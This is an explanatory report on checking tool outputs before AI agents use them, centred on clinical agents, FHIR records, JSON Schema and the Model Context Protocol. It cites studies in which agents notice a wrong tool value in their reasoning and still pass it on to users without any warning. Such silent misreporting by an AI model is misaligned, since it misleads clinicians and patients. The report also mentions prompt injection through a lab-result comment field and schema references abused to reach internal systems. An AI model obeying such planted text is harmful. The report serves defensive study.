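# Validating tool outputs before AI agents use them, with clinical agents as the main case

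## What is a tool output, and how can it be wrong?

An AI agent is a system in which a large language model (a program trained on a large amount of text to produce text) works towards a goal over several steps, using other software called tools. A tool can be a database, a search engine, a calculator or another model. A tool output, or tool result, is the data that a tool returns when the agent calls it. Validation means checking that data before the agent acts on it or shows it to a person.

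In hospitals, for example, agents read patient records and draft orders. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 223 studies in *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*. They count a medical system as an agent if it works in a loop, calls outside tools, keeps a memory between steps, or divides the work among several roles. A model that only answers medical questions from its training does not count.

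### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text, so it cannot open a patient's record. *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* (Ahn, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the model writes a structured request and separate software, the harness, carries it out. The harness then inserts the result into the model's context, the text the model works from when it produces its next step. The model may then make another request, change its plan or give an answer.

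*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple version of this loop to test agents on a simulated hospital record. The record follows FHIR, the standard format hospital systems use to exchange health data. The model receives a clinician's task and a description of nine functions, such as a search for laboratory results. In each round it can read from the record with a GET request, write to it with a POST request (to order a medication, for example), or finish. After a GET request, the harness puts the server's raw response into the context. After a POST request, it checks only that the order is readable as JSON, a common text format for structured data, and then reports success to the model. A run lasts at most eight rounds.

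Nothing in this design checks the server's response before the model reads it. That is fine for a benchmark, where no patient can be harmed, but a wrong potassium value would enter the context in the same form as a right one. The success message is also false, because the harness never sends the order to the server. This is a deliberate shortcut to save time, but it shows that a tool output can be a confirmation as well as a measurement, and that confirmations can also be wrong.

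### Why clinical agents use tools at all

Clinical agents use tools because a patient's results are not in the model's training data. The agents in *PhysicianBench* (2026) can retrieve laboratory results, diagnoses, medication orders and clinical notes, and can create new orders and referrals. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) gives its agents 18 tools, and the one they use most searches laboratory results, vital signs and microbiology.

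The other reason is arithmetic. Goodell and colleagues tested agents on clinical calculation tasks with and without a calculator for the specific task. According to Ahn, the calculators reduced wrong answers from 88% to 16% for agents based on LLaMA, a family of open models, and from 64% to 4.8% for agents based on GPT models. Agents with calculators also did better than agents that looked up documents or wrote and ran their own code, probably because a model that writes its own code still has to recall the formula, while a calculator already contains it. Newer models likely make fewer mistakes without help, so the gap may be smaller now.

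An agent that uses a calculator depends on the calculator being correct. *AgentMD* describes an agent that collected 2,164 clinical calculators from the medical literature and used them to predict patients' risks. It reached 87.7% accuracy, against 40.9% for GPT-4 alone. But Ahn reports that the calculators' computing logic was correct only 87.6% of the time. If that holds for the whole collection, roughly one calculator in eight can return a wrong number without any error message, and it will do so for every patient whose data triggers the fault.

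These results warrant some caution. *MedCalc-Bench*, a larger and manually reviewed test of medical calculation, notes that earlier evaluations of calculator agents, including *AgentMD*, used small or automatically constructed datasets. On broader clinical decision tasks, *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (2026) found only modest gains from agent designs, which used more than ten times as much text and took more than twice as long. The case for tools is strongest when a task needs an exact number or a fact from the record, which is also when a wrong output does the most damage.

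### Checking the input, the output and the answer

An input check examines the request before it runs, for example to confirm that it carries the right patient number and that the agent is allowed to use the function. An output check examines what the tool returns before the model relies on it. An answer check examines the summary or order that the agent produces at the end of the process.

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) gives good reason to doubt that checking the answer is enough, even though the answer is what reaches the patient. The study copies correct runs on the simulated record of Jiang and colleagues and plants one clinical error in each copy, such as a dose ten times too high or a skipped laboratory check. Six language models then judge 416 faulty runs and the correct originals. Each judge's score is the share of pairs in which it flags only the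 faulty copy, minus the share in which it flags only the original, so a judge that flags everything scores zero.

On errors that left the final answer unchanged, judges instructed to go step by step scored −0.01 when they saw only the task and the answer, and they wrongly flagged 54% of correct runs. The score rose to 0.46 when they also saw the agent's tool calls. When they saw the record's responses as well, the score reached 0.81 and they wrongly flagged 7% of correct runs.

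So an answer check needs the tool outputs. In this study, the record's responses were genuine, so the judges could treat them as the truth. But if the record had returned a wrong value, an answer that repeated it would have looked correct. Catching that kind of error requires checking the output itself.

Input errors and output errors are also hard to separate, because a tool that works correctly can return the wrong data when its input is wrong. For some of the planted errors, Ghafouri changed the patient number in a read request and ran the request again. The server correctly returned the data for that number, but the data belonged to another real patient and entered the context as a wrong output.

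### One potassium result, six ways to get it wrong

Suppose a hospital agent must look up a patient's latest serum potassium and draft a replacement order if it is low. The true value is 4.1 mmol/L, which is normal. Jiang and colleagues include nearly the same task. Their dosing rule is to order 10 milliequivalents (mEq) of oral potassium for every 0.1 below the threshold, with a goal of 3.5. If 3.5 is the threshold, the agent should not order potassium for this patient.

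The case is invented, and so are the six faulty returns below.

| What the tool returns | Class | What the agent may draft | Check aimed at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "4.1" as text, where the format requires a number | Malformed | Depends on the software that handles it | Schema check |
| 41 | Implausible | No potassium, but perhaps treatment to lower it | Anomaly detection |
| 3.1, from last week | Stale | 40 mEq | Comparison of the sample's time with the task |
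| 3.3, from another patient | Wrong-entity | 20 mEq | Verification of patient and test |
| 2.9, with everything else in order | False | 60 mEq | Comparison with independent evidence |
| 4.1, with instructions in the comment field | Hostile | Whatever the comment demands | Screening for instructions |

A malformed output breaks the schema, the machine-readable description of the fields, types and allowed values that the data must have. For example, a potassium result may arrive as the text "4.1" when the schema requires a number. A language model would likely read it without trouble, but ordinary code may not. A program that compares values as text goes character by character, so it would place a result of "10.2" below a cutoff of "3.5". It would then treat a dangerously high potassium as low, and the patient would get more potassium.

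An implausible output has the right form but an improbable value, given known limits, the patient's history or other data. For example, no living patient has a serum potassium of 41, which is probably 4.1 with the decimal point missing. Flagging such values is called anomaly detection. An agent that accepts 41 might propose emergency treatment to lower a normal potassium, whereas the other wrong numbers in the table create the opposite danger.

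A stale output was once correct but no longer describes the patient. In medical records, it is easy to mistake a stale result for a current one because a record carries several dates. *MedicalRSI* (2026) includes an instruction sheet that a language model wrote for itself for a potassium task much like this one. The sheet tells the agent to pick the result with the latest observation time and to ignore the date of the last update and the order of the list. An old result may have a recent update date because someone edited it. The agent solved nine of ten test tasks with the sheet and seven without it. Because the difference is only two tasks and the sheet covers more than dates, this is weak evidence of how much the instruction about dates helped.

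A wrong-entity output is true of something else, such as another patient or another test. An accurate urine potassium, for example, is the wrong value for this decision. Neither stale nor wrong-entity values can be detected from the number alone, so the check has to compare the patient number, test code and sample time with what the clinician asked for.

The false output is the hardest of the six to detect. It has the right patient, the right test, a recent time and a believable value, but the value is wrong. This can happen without any software fault, for instance when someone draws blood from an arm with a saline drip and the saline dilutes the sample. Only evidence from outside the output, such as a repeat sample, can reveal the error.

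A hostile output contains text that someone planted to change what the agent does. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. In the example, the measurement is correct, but a comment beside it contains an instruction to order potassium anyway. Checking only the number would miss the comment.

The 41, last week's 3.1, the other patient's 3.3 and the false 2.9 are all silent errors because they arrive in the expected form, with no error message. The classes can overlap. Last week's value from another patient is both stale and wrong-entity, and a check for either error would stop it.

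### Where an output check can sit

The earliest place to check a tool output is the tool server, the program that answers the call. It has direct access to the database and can block text in a number field or an implausible potassium of 41. But it usually lacks the reason for the request, so it may return a value from last week that would be correct for a patient's history but is dangerous to use for today's order.

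Many organisations route all calls from their agents through a gateway, a program that sits between the agents and the tools. The gateway applies one set of rules to every tool. It can also compare the patient number in the request with the one in the return. But if the agent put the wrong number in the request, as in Ghafouri's altered runs, the two numbers match and the gateway lets the result through. The harness is better placed to catch this error because it holds the clinician's original task and can compare the return with it.

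A check can also run just before an action, when there is a drafted order to examine. An order for 60 mEq based on a single reading deserves a second look. A late check can also catch a value that has gone out of date while the agent was working on other steps. The drawback is that a wrong value will by then have been in the context for several rounds, and the agent may already have used it in a note or a message to a colleague. A check before the action therefore seems better as an addition to earlier checks than as a replacement for them.

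### Do these faults occur outside an invented example?

*SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 55 studies and lists 36 ways an agent's work can go wrong. One is the "tool output exception", in which the call succeeds without an error but returns malformed, incorrect or misleading data. Its examples include a broken calculator that returns 205 when the answer is 25, and a map service that finds no grocery stores in a populated area.

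Other entries on the list come close to the remaining classes. Outdated memory covers old tool outputs that an agent stored and reused. External attack covers instructions that arrive through documents or outside services. The list has no entry for the wrong patient. The closest is "API semantic mismatch" (an API is the interface through which programs call each other), where a well-formed response does not fit the request, as when a search for papers from 2020 returns papers from 2024.

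The categories overlap somewhat. The same example, an image tool that misidentifies a tomato as an apple, appears under three headings. The list also shows only that researchers have described these faults, not how common they are.

Reports from working software provide a different kind of evidence. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) test agents under 22 kinds of disturbance and link each kind to a published study or a fault report on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They rechecked every report they cite, replaced two that described something else, and acknowledge that four of the 22 kinds have looser support.

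Six of the disturbances affect what a call returns: a timeout, a rate limit, a rejected login, a server error, a malformed response and a response that no longer fits its schema. Accuracy fell by about 30 percentage points on average across 21 models. In all six cases, the harness replaces the tool's result with a sentence describing what went wrong. When the response is malformed, for example, the model sees only a message that the data was unreadable. This measures how well a model recovers from a failure it has been told about, which is much easier to handle than a wrong but believable value such as 2.9.

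The fault reports also fit less well than their labels suggest. Those for malformed data and changed schemas both concern Ollama, a program for running language models, rather than a tool that returned bad data. In one, Ollama returned malformed JSON and the agent's tool call silently disappeared. In the other, Ollama crashed after an update to a tool's definition. The report closest to a silent error concerns a tool for NetBox, a program that keeps an inventory of computer networks. A misleading description of a filter led the tool to return every record instead of the matching ones, with no warning. In a hospital, the same fault would return every patient's potassium results when the agent requested one patient's. The catalogue contains no cases of tools returning stale, wrong-patient or hostile data.

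## Do agents notice wrong tool outputs by themselves?

When researchers corrupt a tool's output, agents usually react to an error message but often accept a wrong value in the expected format. Hospitals would have less need for separate checks if agents reliably caught wrong results on their own.

### The broken calculator

*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) gave five language models 300 short arithmetic problems, such as 9 × (20 + 7), each with a calculator's result. It simulated a broken calculator by replacing a digit, changing the size of the number or flipping its sign, so that a correct answer of 25 might become 21, 205 or −25. The wrong results came with no error message.

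The models, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, could solve many of the problems without help. With the broken calculator, their accuracy fell as much as 47% below their best result without a tool. They tended to copy the wrong number and make up a justification for it. However, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 coped well when only the sign was wrong.

Sun and colleagues then added a short warning that the tool "can sometimes give incorrect answers" and asked the model to verify the output. Among models that reasoned step by step, accuracy with the broken calculator rose from 46% to 81% for GPT-3.5 and from 60% to 84% for Command-R+. GPT-4 improved only from 86% to 89%, since it already caught most errors. Giving the model a confidence score for the calculator or a checklist of things to examine worked about as well as the warning.

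This suggests that a warning can help a lot, but the test was easy. The model had only one result to judge and could redo the sum itself. The calculator in these figures was also always wrong, so a model that ignored it would have scored well. A hospital agent usually has several steps to complete, and it can't recompute a blood test.

### How often do agents repeat a plausible error?

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, with 14 recent models and three tools: web search, a code executor that runs programs the agent writes, and a sub-agent (another language model that reads a document and reports back).

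For web search, the researchers used 418 factual questions and had a language model rewrite the search results to support a wrong answer. In the plausible version, this answer was a real value that had once been correct or was easy to confuse with the right one. For example, the results named Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor, as the current chancellor of Germany. For the sub-agent, they replaced one main claim in a five-sentence summary with a false one.

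For the code executor, they multiplied or divided every number in the output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and in half the problems they also reversed the sign. The false potassium of 2.9 from the earlier example would be a plausible error by this standard, because it is the true value, 4.1, divided by about 1.4.

The adoption rate is the share of runs in which the agent's final answer contains the planted error, among runs in which a tool returned that error. The override rate is the same share, limited to questions that the model answers correctly without a tool in at least two of three attempts. The override rate is a better measure of misplaced trust, because an agent that can't answer a question without the tool has little basis for rejecting the tool's output.

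| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

These averages cover plausible errors, and the models differed widely. With web search, the share of errors adopted ranged from 41.1% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 83.4% for GPT-5.4 nano. With the code executor, Muse Glimmer, a model from Meta, adopted only 4.9% of the errors, while GPT-5.4 nano adopted 60.4%. GPT-5.4 nano could solve 93.6% of these problems without the tool, so most of the wrong answers it adopted were to problems it could have solved by itself.

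Many of the 14 models are small, so Yang and colleagues also tested four larger ones on 90 of the search questions. Adoption was 48.9% for Grok 4.6, 49.2% for Claude Opus 4.8, 52.0% for GPT-5.4 and 59.3% for Claude Sonnet 5. Override rates ranged from 33.3% to 40.0%. Larger models seem to resist planted errors somewhat better, but they still repeated about half of them. The sample is small (the plausible range for Claude Sonnet 5's override rate is 14% to 55%), and later models may do better.

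### Which errors do agents catch?

Agents were better at rejecting values that made no sense. When the search results gave the answer to a different question, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, average adoption fell to 12.6%. Adoption was higher, at 36.9%, for invented names and absurd numbers or dates. A likely reason is that an invented name is still the right type of answer for the question.

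With the code executor, agents adopted 56.3% of the plausible errors that kept the sign, but only 14.7% of those that reversed it. This is a concern for laboratory results such as potassium, which are never negative, because a wrong value will rarely have a clue as obvious as a reversed sign.

Agents also adopted more errors on subjects they knew less about. In web search, the adoption rate was 59.7% for facts that never change and 76.6% for facts that change quickly. With the sub-agent, it was 24.0% for well-known older papers and 55.4% for papers published after the models' training. Knowing the right answer did not always prevent this. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II, a monkey, after reading the false search results.

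A patient's potassium is an extreme case because the model can't know it from training. In the closest experiment, a sub-agent read a long text and sent a report to the agent, which then answered a multiple-choice question without seeing the text itself. Yang and colleagues falsified the one sentence in the report that decided the answer, and seven models adopted the error in 94.7% of runs. A hospital agent that asks another model to summarise a patient's record is in much the same position.

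General medical knowledge should help agents catch some errors. An agent may reject a potassium of 41, but this knowledge gives it no reason to doubt an incorrect result of 2.9, because that value is possible.

Errors from several tools can also combine. In 54 tasks, agents had to look up a fact and then use it in a calculation. Six models solved more than 98% of these tasks when the tools returned correct outputs. Accuracy fell to 19.8% when search and the code executor both returned plausible errors, and to 26.2% when the sub-agent and the code executor did.

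### Does it matter that the error comes from a tool?

Yang and colleagues gave six models the same kinds of wrong information through a tool call, in the user's message, and under a heading marked as context. Where the information appeared made little difference for false search results and summaries, except that models adopted false search results somewhat more often under the context heading.

The results for the code executor were very different. Models adopted 40.2% of wrong numbers when the tool returned them, but only 1.8% when the user stated them and 3.8% when they appeared as context. The models could evidently do the arithmetic, but they often didn't rely on it after calling the tool. Part of the gap may come from the code executor's prompt, which instructed the model to use the tool to solve the problem.

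Hospitals may find it easier to test an agent by pasting a wrong result into a prompt and asking the model about it than by connecting a faulty tool, but they could then greatly underestimate how often the agent accepts a wrong calculation.

### Suspecting an error and repeating it anyway

An agent can question a result in its reasoning and still give it to the user. Yang and colleagues used a language model to examine the reasoning behind answers that had adopted a plausible error. Two of the models, both from the Qwen family, expose their full reasoning. In their runs with the code executor, the researchers found a conflict mentioned in 87.9% of cases for the smaller model and 96.0% for the larger one. The correct value appeared in the reasoning in 73.0% and 64.2% of cases, respectively.

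The models rarely passed this on in their final answers. The smaller model warned the user in none of 355 cases and the larger one in 12 of 173. Across all 14 models, in web search and code execution, only 4.2% of answers that repeated an error included a warning. Muse Glimmer gave most of these warnings, and the rate without it was 1.5%.

The high figures for conflicts need some caution because they include remarks about rounding and formatting, which are not always signs of suspicion. They also come from one model family, because the GPT and Gemini models provide only summaries of their reasoning, and many runs had no readable summary.

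Yang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the activations of each of three models, the numbers a model computes internally, just after the first result from the code executor. They used only runs in which the model went on to accept the result. The classifier still separated correct from corrupted results with a score of at least 0.993, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The models' activations therefore differed when the result was wrong, even though their answers didn't reflect it.

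This could eventually give developers a way to detect errors that the agent doesn't report. Using it to change the agent's behaviour was harder. The researchers pushed the activations in the direction associated with corrupted results, which lowered adoption in Qwen3-30B from 58% to 45% on 100 problems. A stronger push lowered adoption further, but accuracy with a correct tool fell from 100% to 10%. These findings come only from arithmetic, where the model can often work out the right answer. They may not carry over to a patient's potassium level, because the model has nothing to compare that value with.

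### Loud and quiet failures

The tasks so far are mostly short questions. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) used 24 longer tasks in simulated software, such as a file system, a travel booking service and a trading platform. Six models completed 1,920 trials. Some trials had no fault, and the rest had one fault that could occur once.

Three of the faults gave the agent an error message. They were a timeout, a missing tool and a call that failed as if someone had renamed one of its parameters. The fourth was a silent error, in which the tool returned wrong data without an error message, such as a number that was off by 20 to 60% or a list with one item missing.

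A language model then read the tool call, the result and what the agent said next, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. It was not told which trials had faults. Its judgements matched a human coder's in 85.9% of the 92 trials both assessed.

| What the tool returned | Agent treated the result as a problem |
|---|---|
| An error message | 91.3% |
| A wrong value in the expected form | 58.8% |
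| A correct result | 26.8% |

The rates for the three loud faults were within one percentage point of each other, although each fault required a different response. Kraishan concludes that agents respond more to the error message than to the content of the result. All six tool faults in AgentRobustBench are loud faults, which agents usually notice.

The 58.8% for quiet faults probably overstates how well agents detect them. Agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of the trials where the tool had worked correctly. If they would have reported problems equally often in the quiet-fault trials without the fault, the wrong value accounts for only 32 of the 58.8 percentage points.

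Quiet faults seemed to do little damage to the tasks. Runs with a quiet fault ended in the same state as a normal run 60.4% of the time, compared with 63.3% for two runs without faults. But this measure only covers changes the agent makes to the software. If a hospital agent told a doctor that a patient's potassium was 2.9 when it was actually normal, and changed nothing in the record, that error would count as a full recovery.

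### Do reasoning models notice more?

Kraishan compared three reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models treated a faulty result as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often. They changed their next action 10.4 points more often but recovered at about the same rate. The gap in noticing was largest for Qwen, at 16.6 points, and too small to be reliable for DeepSeek.

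Yang and colleagues instead measured how often models adopted tool errors, and found that reasoning models did so less often. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B adopted 57.7% of plausible search errors, compared with 75.7% for the ordinary version. With the code executor, the rates were 19.2% and 37.9%. The smaller Qwen model showed the same pattern.

These findings may both be right, even though they seem to conflict. Kraishan's measure depends on what the agent says, so an agent that notices an error and works around it without reporting it counts as having missed it. The reasoning texts from Qwen show that models often question a result without telling the user. Reasoning may therefore reduce the number of errors an agent repeats without making it more likely to report them. In a hospital, this would protect the current patient but leave the staff unaware that a tool is faulty.

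### When is a misleading tool worse than no tool?

In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested whether an unreliable tool is better than none. They kept the agent and its instructions the same and varied only whether the tool returned correct evidence, misleading evidence or no evidence.

| Task and model | Correct evidence | No evidence | Misleading evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
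| Questions that need several facts, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| Questions that need several facts, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Fact-checking, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| School mathematics with a calculator, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

The scores for questions that need several facts are F1 scores on a scale of 0 to 100, which measure how closely the words of an answer match the correct one. The other scores are percentages of correct answers. In every row, the agent did much worse with misleading evidence than with none.

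The misleading search results in the table were paragraphs from the wrong pages, a fairly crude error. But results from pages on a closely related topic also lowered Qwen2.5-7B's F1 score, from 22.3 without evidence to 9.5.

A low score doesn't always mean the agent accepted false information. With misleading evidence, GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its eight permitted steps, so in many runs it probably kept searching until it ran out of steps. The models are also old, and newer ones may do better.

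Agents recovered much better from a temporary error. When only the first search was misleading and later ones were correct, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1, well above its score without evidence. A wrong value stored in a hospital database is more like a persistent error, because the agent will get the same value each time it queries the database.

In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) disturbed four parts of a tool call: the tool's description, the user's request, the returned data and the conditions under which the tool ran. Across 15,456 test cases and seven models, disturbances to the returned data were the main cause of lost performance. The test requires the model to recover the right answer from the disturbed data, so it measures whether agents can repair an error as well as whether they notice it. The results suggest that developers who improve only tool descriptions and requests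 will leave the largest weakness in place.

### Is a better prompt enough?

A prompt is the easiest remedy because it requires no new software. Yang and colleagues tested three additional instructions on six models. With "Compare", the agent had to compare the tool's result with its own knowledge and the task's requirements. With "Verify", it had to look for independent evidence if the result conflicted with either. In web search, for example, it had to "issue one substantively different follow-up query". With "Disclose", it had to report conflicting evidence to the user and explain its choice.

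| Added instruction | Adoption, web search | Adoption, sub-agent | Adoption, code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Compare | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| Verify | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
| Disclose | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

Compare had the largest effect on web search and the sub-agent, but it also made agents less accurate when the tool was right. In web search, accuracy with correct results fell from 94.2% to 90.9%. Nearly all of this loss came from Qwen3-30B, whose accuracy fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. Verify kept accuracy about the same with all three tools, so Yang and colleagues consider it the best balance.

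Verify might work better in practice than it did here. The researchers also edited the follow-up searches, so an agent that looked for independent evidence usually found the same wrong answer. The code executor also changed every number by the same factor each time, but an agent could have exposed that fault by running a sum with a known answer, such as 1 + 1. With the code executor, Verify cut GPT-5.4 nano's adoption by 29 percentage points but hardly changed Gemma 4 31B's.

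Other remedies also had limited effects. When the researchers labelled the false search results as having low reliability and told models to consider the label, adoption fell only to 70.3%. Without that instruction, the labels had no clear effect. Training models to prefer answers that did not rely on corrupted results lowered adoption by less than five percentage points. Ordinary fine-tuning on successful examples raised adoption by 12 percentage points in one model.

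Kraishan tested a simpler instruction, which was to briefly check after every tool call whether the result was as expected. The share of results that Claude Haiku 4.5 treated as a problem rose by 0.6 percentage points without reasoning and 2.5 points with reasoning, but both increases could be due to chance. For quiet faults, the share fell from 60.6% to 59.6%.

Kraishan's instruction may have failed where Verify had some success because it only asks the agent to think about the result, while Verify asks for a specific action, such as another search. It may also have failed because, unlike the warning from Sun and colleagues, it doesn't say that the tool may be wrong. Kraishan also suggests that judging a single result on request, as in that earlier test, is easier than spotting a problem in the middle of a longer task.

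The difference may also be smaller than it looks. Verify lowered adoption by 4 to 10 points on average, and its effect varied by model. Kraishan ran about 96 trials with quiet faults under each prompt, so a change of that size would be hard to distinguish from chance. The measures also differ. An agent that silently corrected more errors would lower its adoption rate without raising its rate of reported problems.

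Zhang and colleagues also found that a prompt warning the agent about unreliable tools raised F1 scores by only 1.4 to 5.7 points, depending on the model and the share of corrupted results. They then tried a check outside the model, in which software ran each query twice and discarded results that didn't match. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by up to 5.9 points but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by up to 4.8, probably because Llama had too little stored knowledge to answer without the discarded results. The check also misses errors that stay the same between queries. If the record contained a false potassium of 2.9, both queries would return it and the check would accept it.

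An instruction like Verify is probably worth including because it adds little overhead. But an agent that still repeats 70% of plausible search errors needs checks that don't depend on its own judgement.

### What planted errors cannot show

These experiments measure how agents respond to wrong tool results, but not how often real tools return them. The risk to patients depends on both. About one in eight of *AgentMD*'s calculators have faulty logic, which is closer to a real error rate, but that figure covers only one collection.

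Planted errors may also be easier or harder to notice than real ones. Yang and colleagues edited the search results so they all supported the same wrong answer, whereas real web pages often disagree. Few real faults would change every number by the same factor. None of the experiments used patient records, so the exact percentages may not apply to clinical agents.

The real error rate also determines whether an agent's warnings are useful. Suppose that one tool output in a hundred is wrong and that an agent flags wrong and correct outputs at the same rates as the agents in Kraishan's trials. Out of 10,000 outputs, it would flag about 59 of the 100 wrong ones, but also about 2,650 of the 9,900 correct ones. Only about one warning in 46 would be justified, and doctors would probably soon ignore the warnings.

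## What does a schema check catch, and what does it miss?

The simplest check that runs outside the model is a schema check, in which ordinary software compares a tool output with a description of the form it should have. It takes almost no compute and gives the same result every time for the same output. It catches malformed outputs and some absurd numbers but misses most silent errors.

### How JSON Schema works

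JSON Schema is a widely used language for describing JSON data. JSON has six kinds of value: objects (sets of named fields), arrays (lists), strings (text), numbers, booleans (true or false), and null. A schema contains rules, known as keywords, and a program called a validator tests data against them.

This schema describes one potassium result for the hospital agent:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
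  "properties": {
    "patient_id":   { "type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]{8}$" },
    "test":         { "enum": ["serum potassium"] },
    "value":        { "type": "number", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 15 },
    "unit":         { "enum": ["mmol/L"] },
    "collected_at": { "type": "string", "format": "date-time" },
    "comment":      { "type": "string" }
  },
  "required": ["patient_id", "test", "value", "unit", "collected_at"],
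  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The `type` keyword sets the kind of value, and `enum` lists the only values a field may have. `minimum` and `maximum` set the numeric limits. `pattern` sets the form a text value must take, here exactly eight digits. `required` lists the fields that must be present, which are all of them except the comment. The last line rejects any field the schema doesn't name.

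JSON Schema is permissive by default, so a schema can easily check less than it appears to. Without the `required` list, an empty object would pass. The numeric limits apply only to numbers, so without `"type": "number"` the text "4.1" would also pass. Many validators don't enforce `format`, so they would accept "last Tuesday" as a collection time.

### Six potassium results against one schema

Suppose that each of the six faulty returns from the earlier example includes all the required fields.

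| What the tool returns | Schema check | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "4.1" as text | Fails | The value must be a number |
| 41 | Fails | The value is above 15 |
| 3.1, from last week | Passes | The date is valid, however old it is |
| 3.3, from another patient | Passes | The other patient's number also has eight digits |
| 2.9, with everything else in order | Passes | The value is within the limits |
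| 4.1, with instructions in the comment field | Passes | The comment can be any text |

The potassium value of 41 fails only because this schema has an upper limit. The limit is wide on purpose, because a maximum of 6 would block the results of patients who urgently need treatment for high potassium.

The stale and wrong-patient results pass because the schema checks each result in isolation. JSON Schema has no keyword that compares a date with the current time or a patient number with the agent's request. The harness could generate a schema for each call that allows only the requested patient's number, which would reject the wrong patient's 3.3. A tool's published schema can't do this because it has to work for every patient.

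No reasonable schema would stop the false 2.9, since a real patient could have that value.

The schema could block the hostile comment by leaving out the comment field. But it would also reject results with useful comments, such as a note that red blood cells burst in the sample, which can falsely raise the potassium reading.

### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to other software. An MCP server offers tools, and an MCP client, part of the agent's harness, calls them. Developers usually build both with a software development kit (SDK). In July 2026, the MCP project counted close to half a billion monthly downloads across its main SDKs (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

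The 28 July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol lets a tool declare an output schema but doesn't require one. If a tool declares a schema, the server must return structured data that conforms to it, and the client should validate the data against it. Under a separate list of security measures, clients should "validate tool results before passing to LLM", whether or not there is a schema.

In such standards, "must" marks a requirement, while "should" marks a recommendation that developers can set aside for a good reason. A client that never checks results can therefore still comply with the protocol, and so can a server that declares no output schemas. The rules for tools also don't specify what a client should do when a result fails the check. The client could block the result, call the tool again or show a warning.

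The server has the stricter duty, but a hospital that buys its tools from other companies is less likely to control the server than any other part. A server's own check can catch its programming mistakes, but it doesn't help if the server skips the check or declares a schema that is too loose. The hospital therefore has good reason to run its own check too.

### From JSON objects to any JSON value

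The Model Context Protocol introduced structured tool output in June 2025. At first, the structured data had to be a JSON object, and the output schema could use only the keywords `type`, `properties` and `required` at its top level. Hungerford (2025) then proposed JSON Schema 2020-12 as the default for tools that didn't name a version.

The object rule was awkward for tools that return lists, such as a search for laboratory results, because developers had to wrap the array in an object. McBride and Hungerford (2026), in *Tools inputSchema & outputSchema Conform to JSON Schema 2020-12*, proposed removing the rule. They report that FastMCP, a popular Python toolkit, wrapped such results automatically and that this caused bugs. In one case, a schema without the expected object type broke every tool on the server.

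Their proposal, SEP-2106, became part of the July 2026 version. A tool can now return any JSON value, including a list or a single number, and its output schema can use the full JSON Schema 2020-12 language, including conditional rules. For example, a hospital could require a value in every potassium result marked "final" but not in those marked "pending".

The change also permits weaker schemas. In JSON Schema, the empty schema `{}` accepts everything, so a tool can now declare an output schema that checks nothing. Under the old rule, the data at least had to be an object.

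More expressive schemas create some risk for the validator. A schema can refer to another schema at a web address, and an attacker could use that address to make a client that fetches schemas automatically contact a hospital's internal systems. McBride and Hungerford therefore prohibit automatic fetching. They also recommend limiting a schema's complexity or the time spent checking it, because a malicious schema could overload the validator.

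Their proposal states that implementations "MUST continue to validate all inputs and outputs against declared schemas", but the rules for tools still say only that clients should do so. A developer who reads only those rules could reasonably treat the client's check as optional.

### The model may not read the data that passed the check

An MCP tool result can carry the same information twice, as structured data for software and as content such as text. The protocol recommends that the text include a copy of the structured data, but some of its examples use an ordinary sentence instead. The output schema covers only the structured data, and no rule for tools requires the client to compare the two.

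A server could return a structured value of 4.1 with the text "Potassium 41 mmol/L". If the client validates the structured value but gives the model the text, the check passes and the model receives 41. This could happen by accident, for example if separate parts of the server's code produce the value and the text.

*Structured Content vs Content*, a survey last updated in June 2026, used the source code of 18 open-source projects to examine what MCP clients pass to the model. It counted one project twice because the Python and .NET versions behave differently.

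| What the client gives the model | Clients | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 10 | Gemini CLI, Cline, Zed |
| Structured data if present, otherwise text | 4 | Codex, VS Code |
| Both | 4 | Google's adk-python, opencode |
| Both if present, but structured data alone if the text is empty | 1 | hermes-agent |

In just over half of these clients, the model normally doesn't see the data that a schema check would cover. Five others give the model both versions when both are present, so it could rely on either if they disagree. The four that prefer structured data give the model only the data that the schema describes.

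Some clients also behave differently depending on the task. Goose normally gives the model the text, but defaults to structured data when the model writes code to process results. A hospital would therefore need to test the exact version and mode it plans to use.

The survey is good evidence of what these programs did, because it links each finding to a fixed version of the code. However, it came out before the July specification and doesn't record whether the clients validate anything. It also covers only open-source clients, and closed products may differ. In *How 'content' and 'structuredContent' in the tool response is handed*, a user reports that ChatGPT seemed to use only the structured data, but this is one person's observation.

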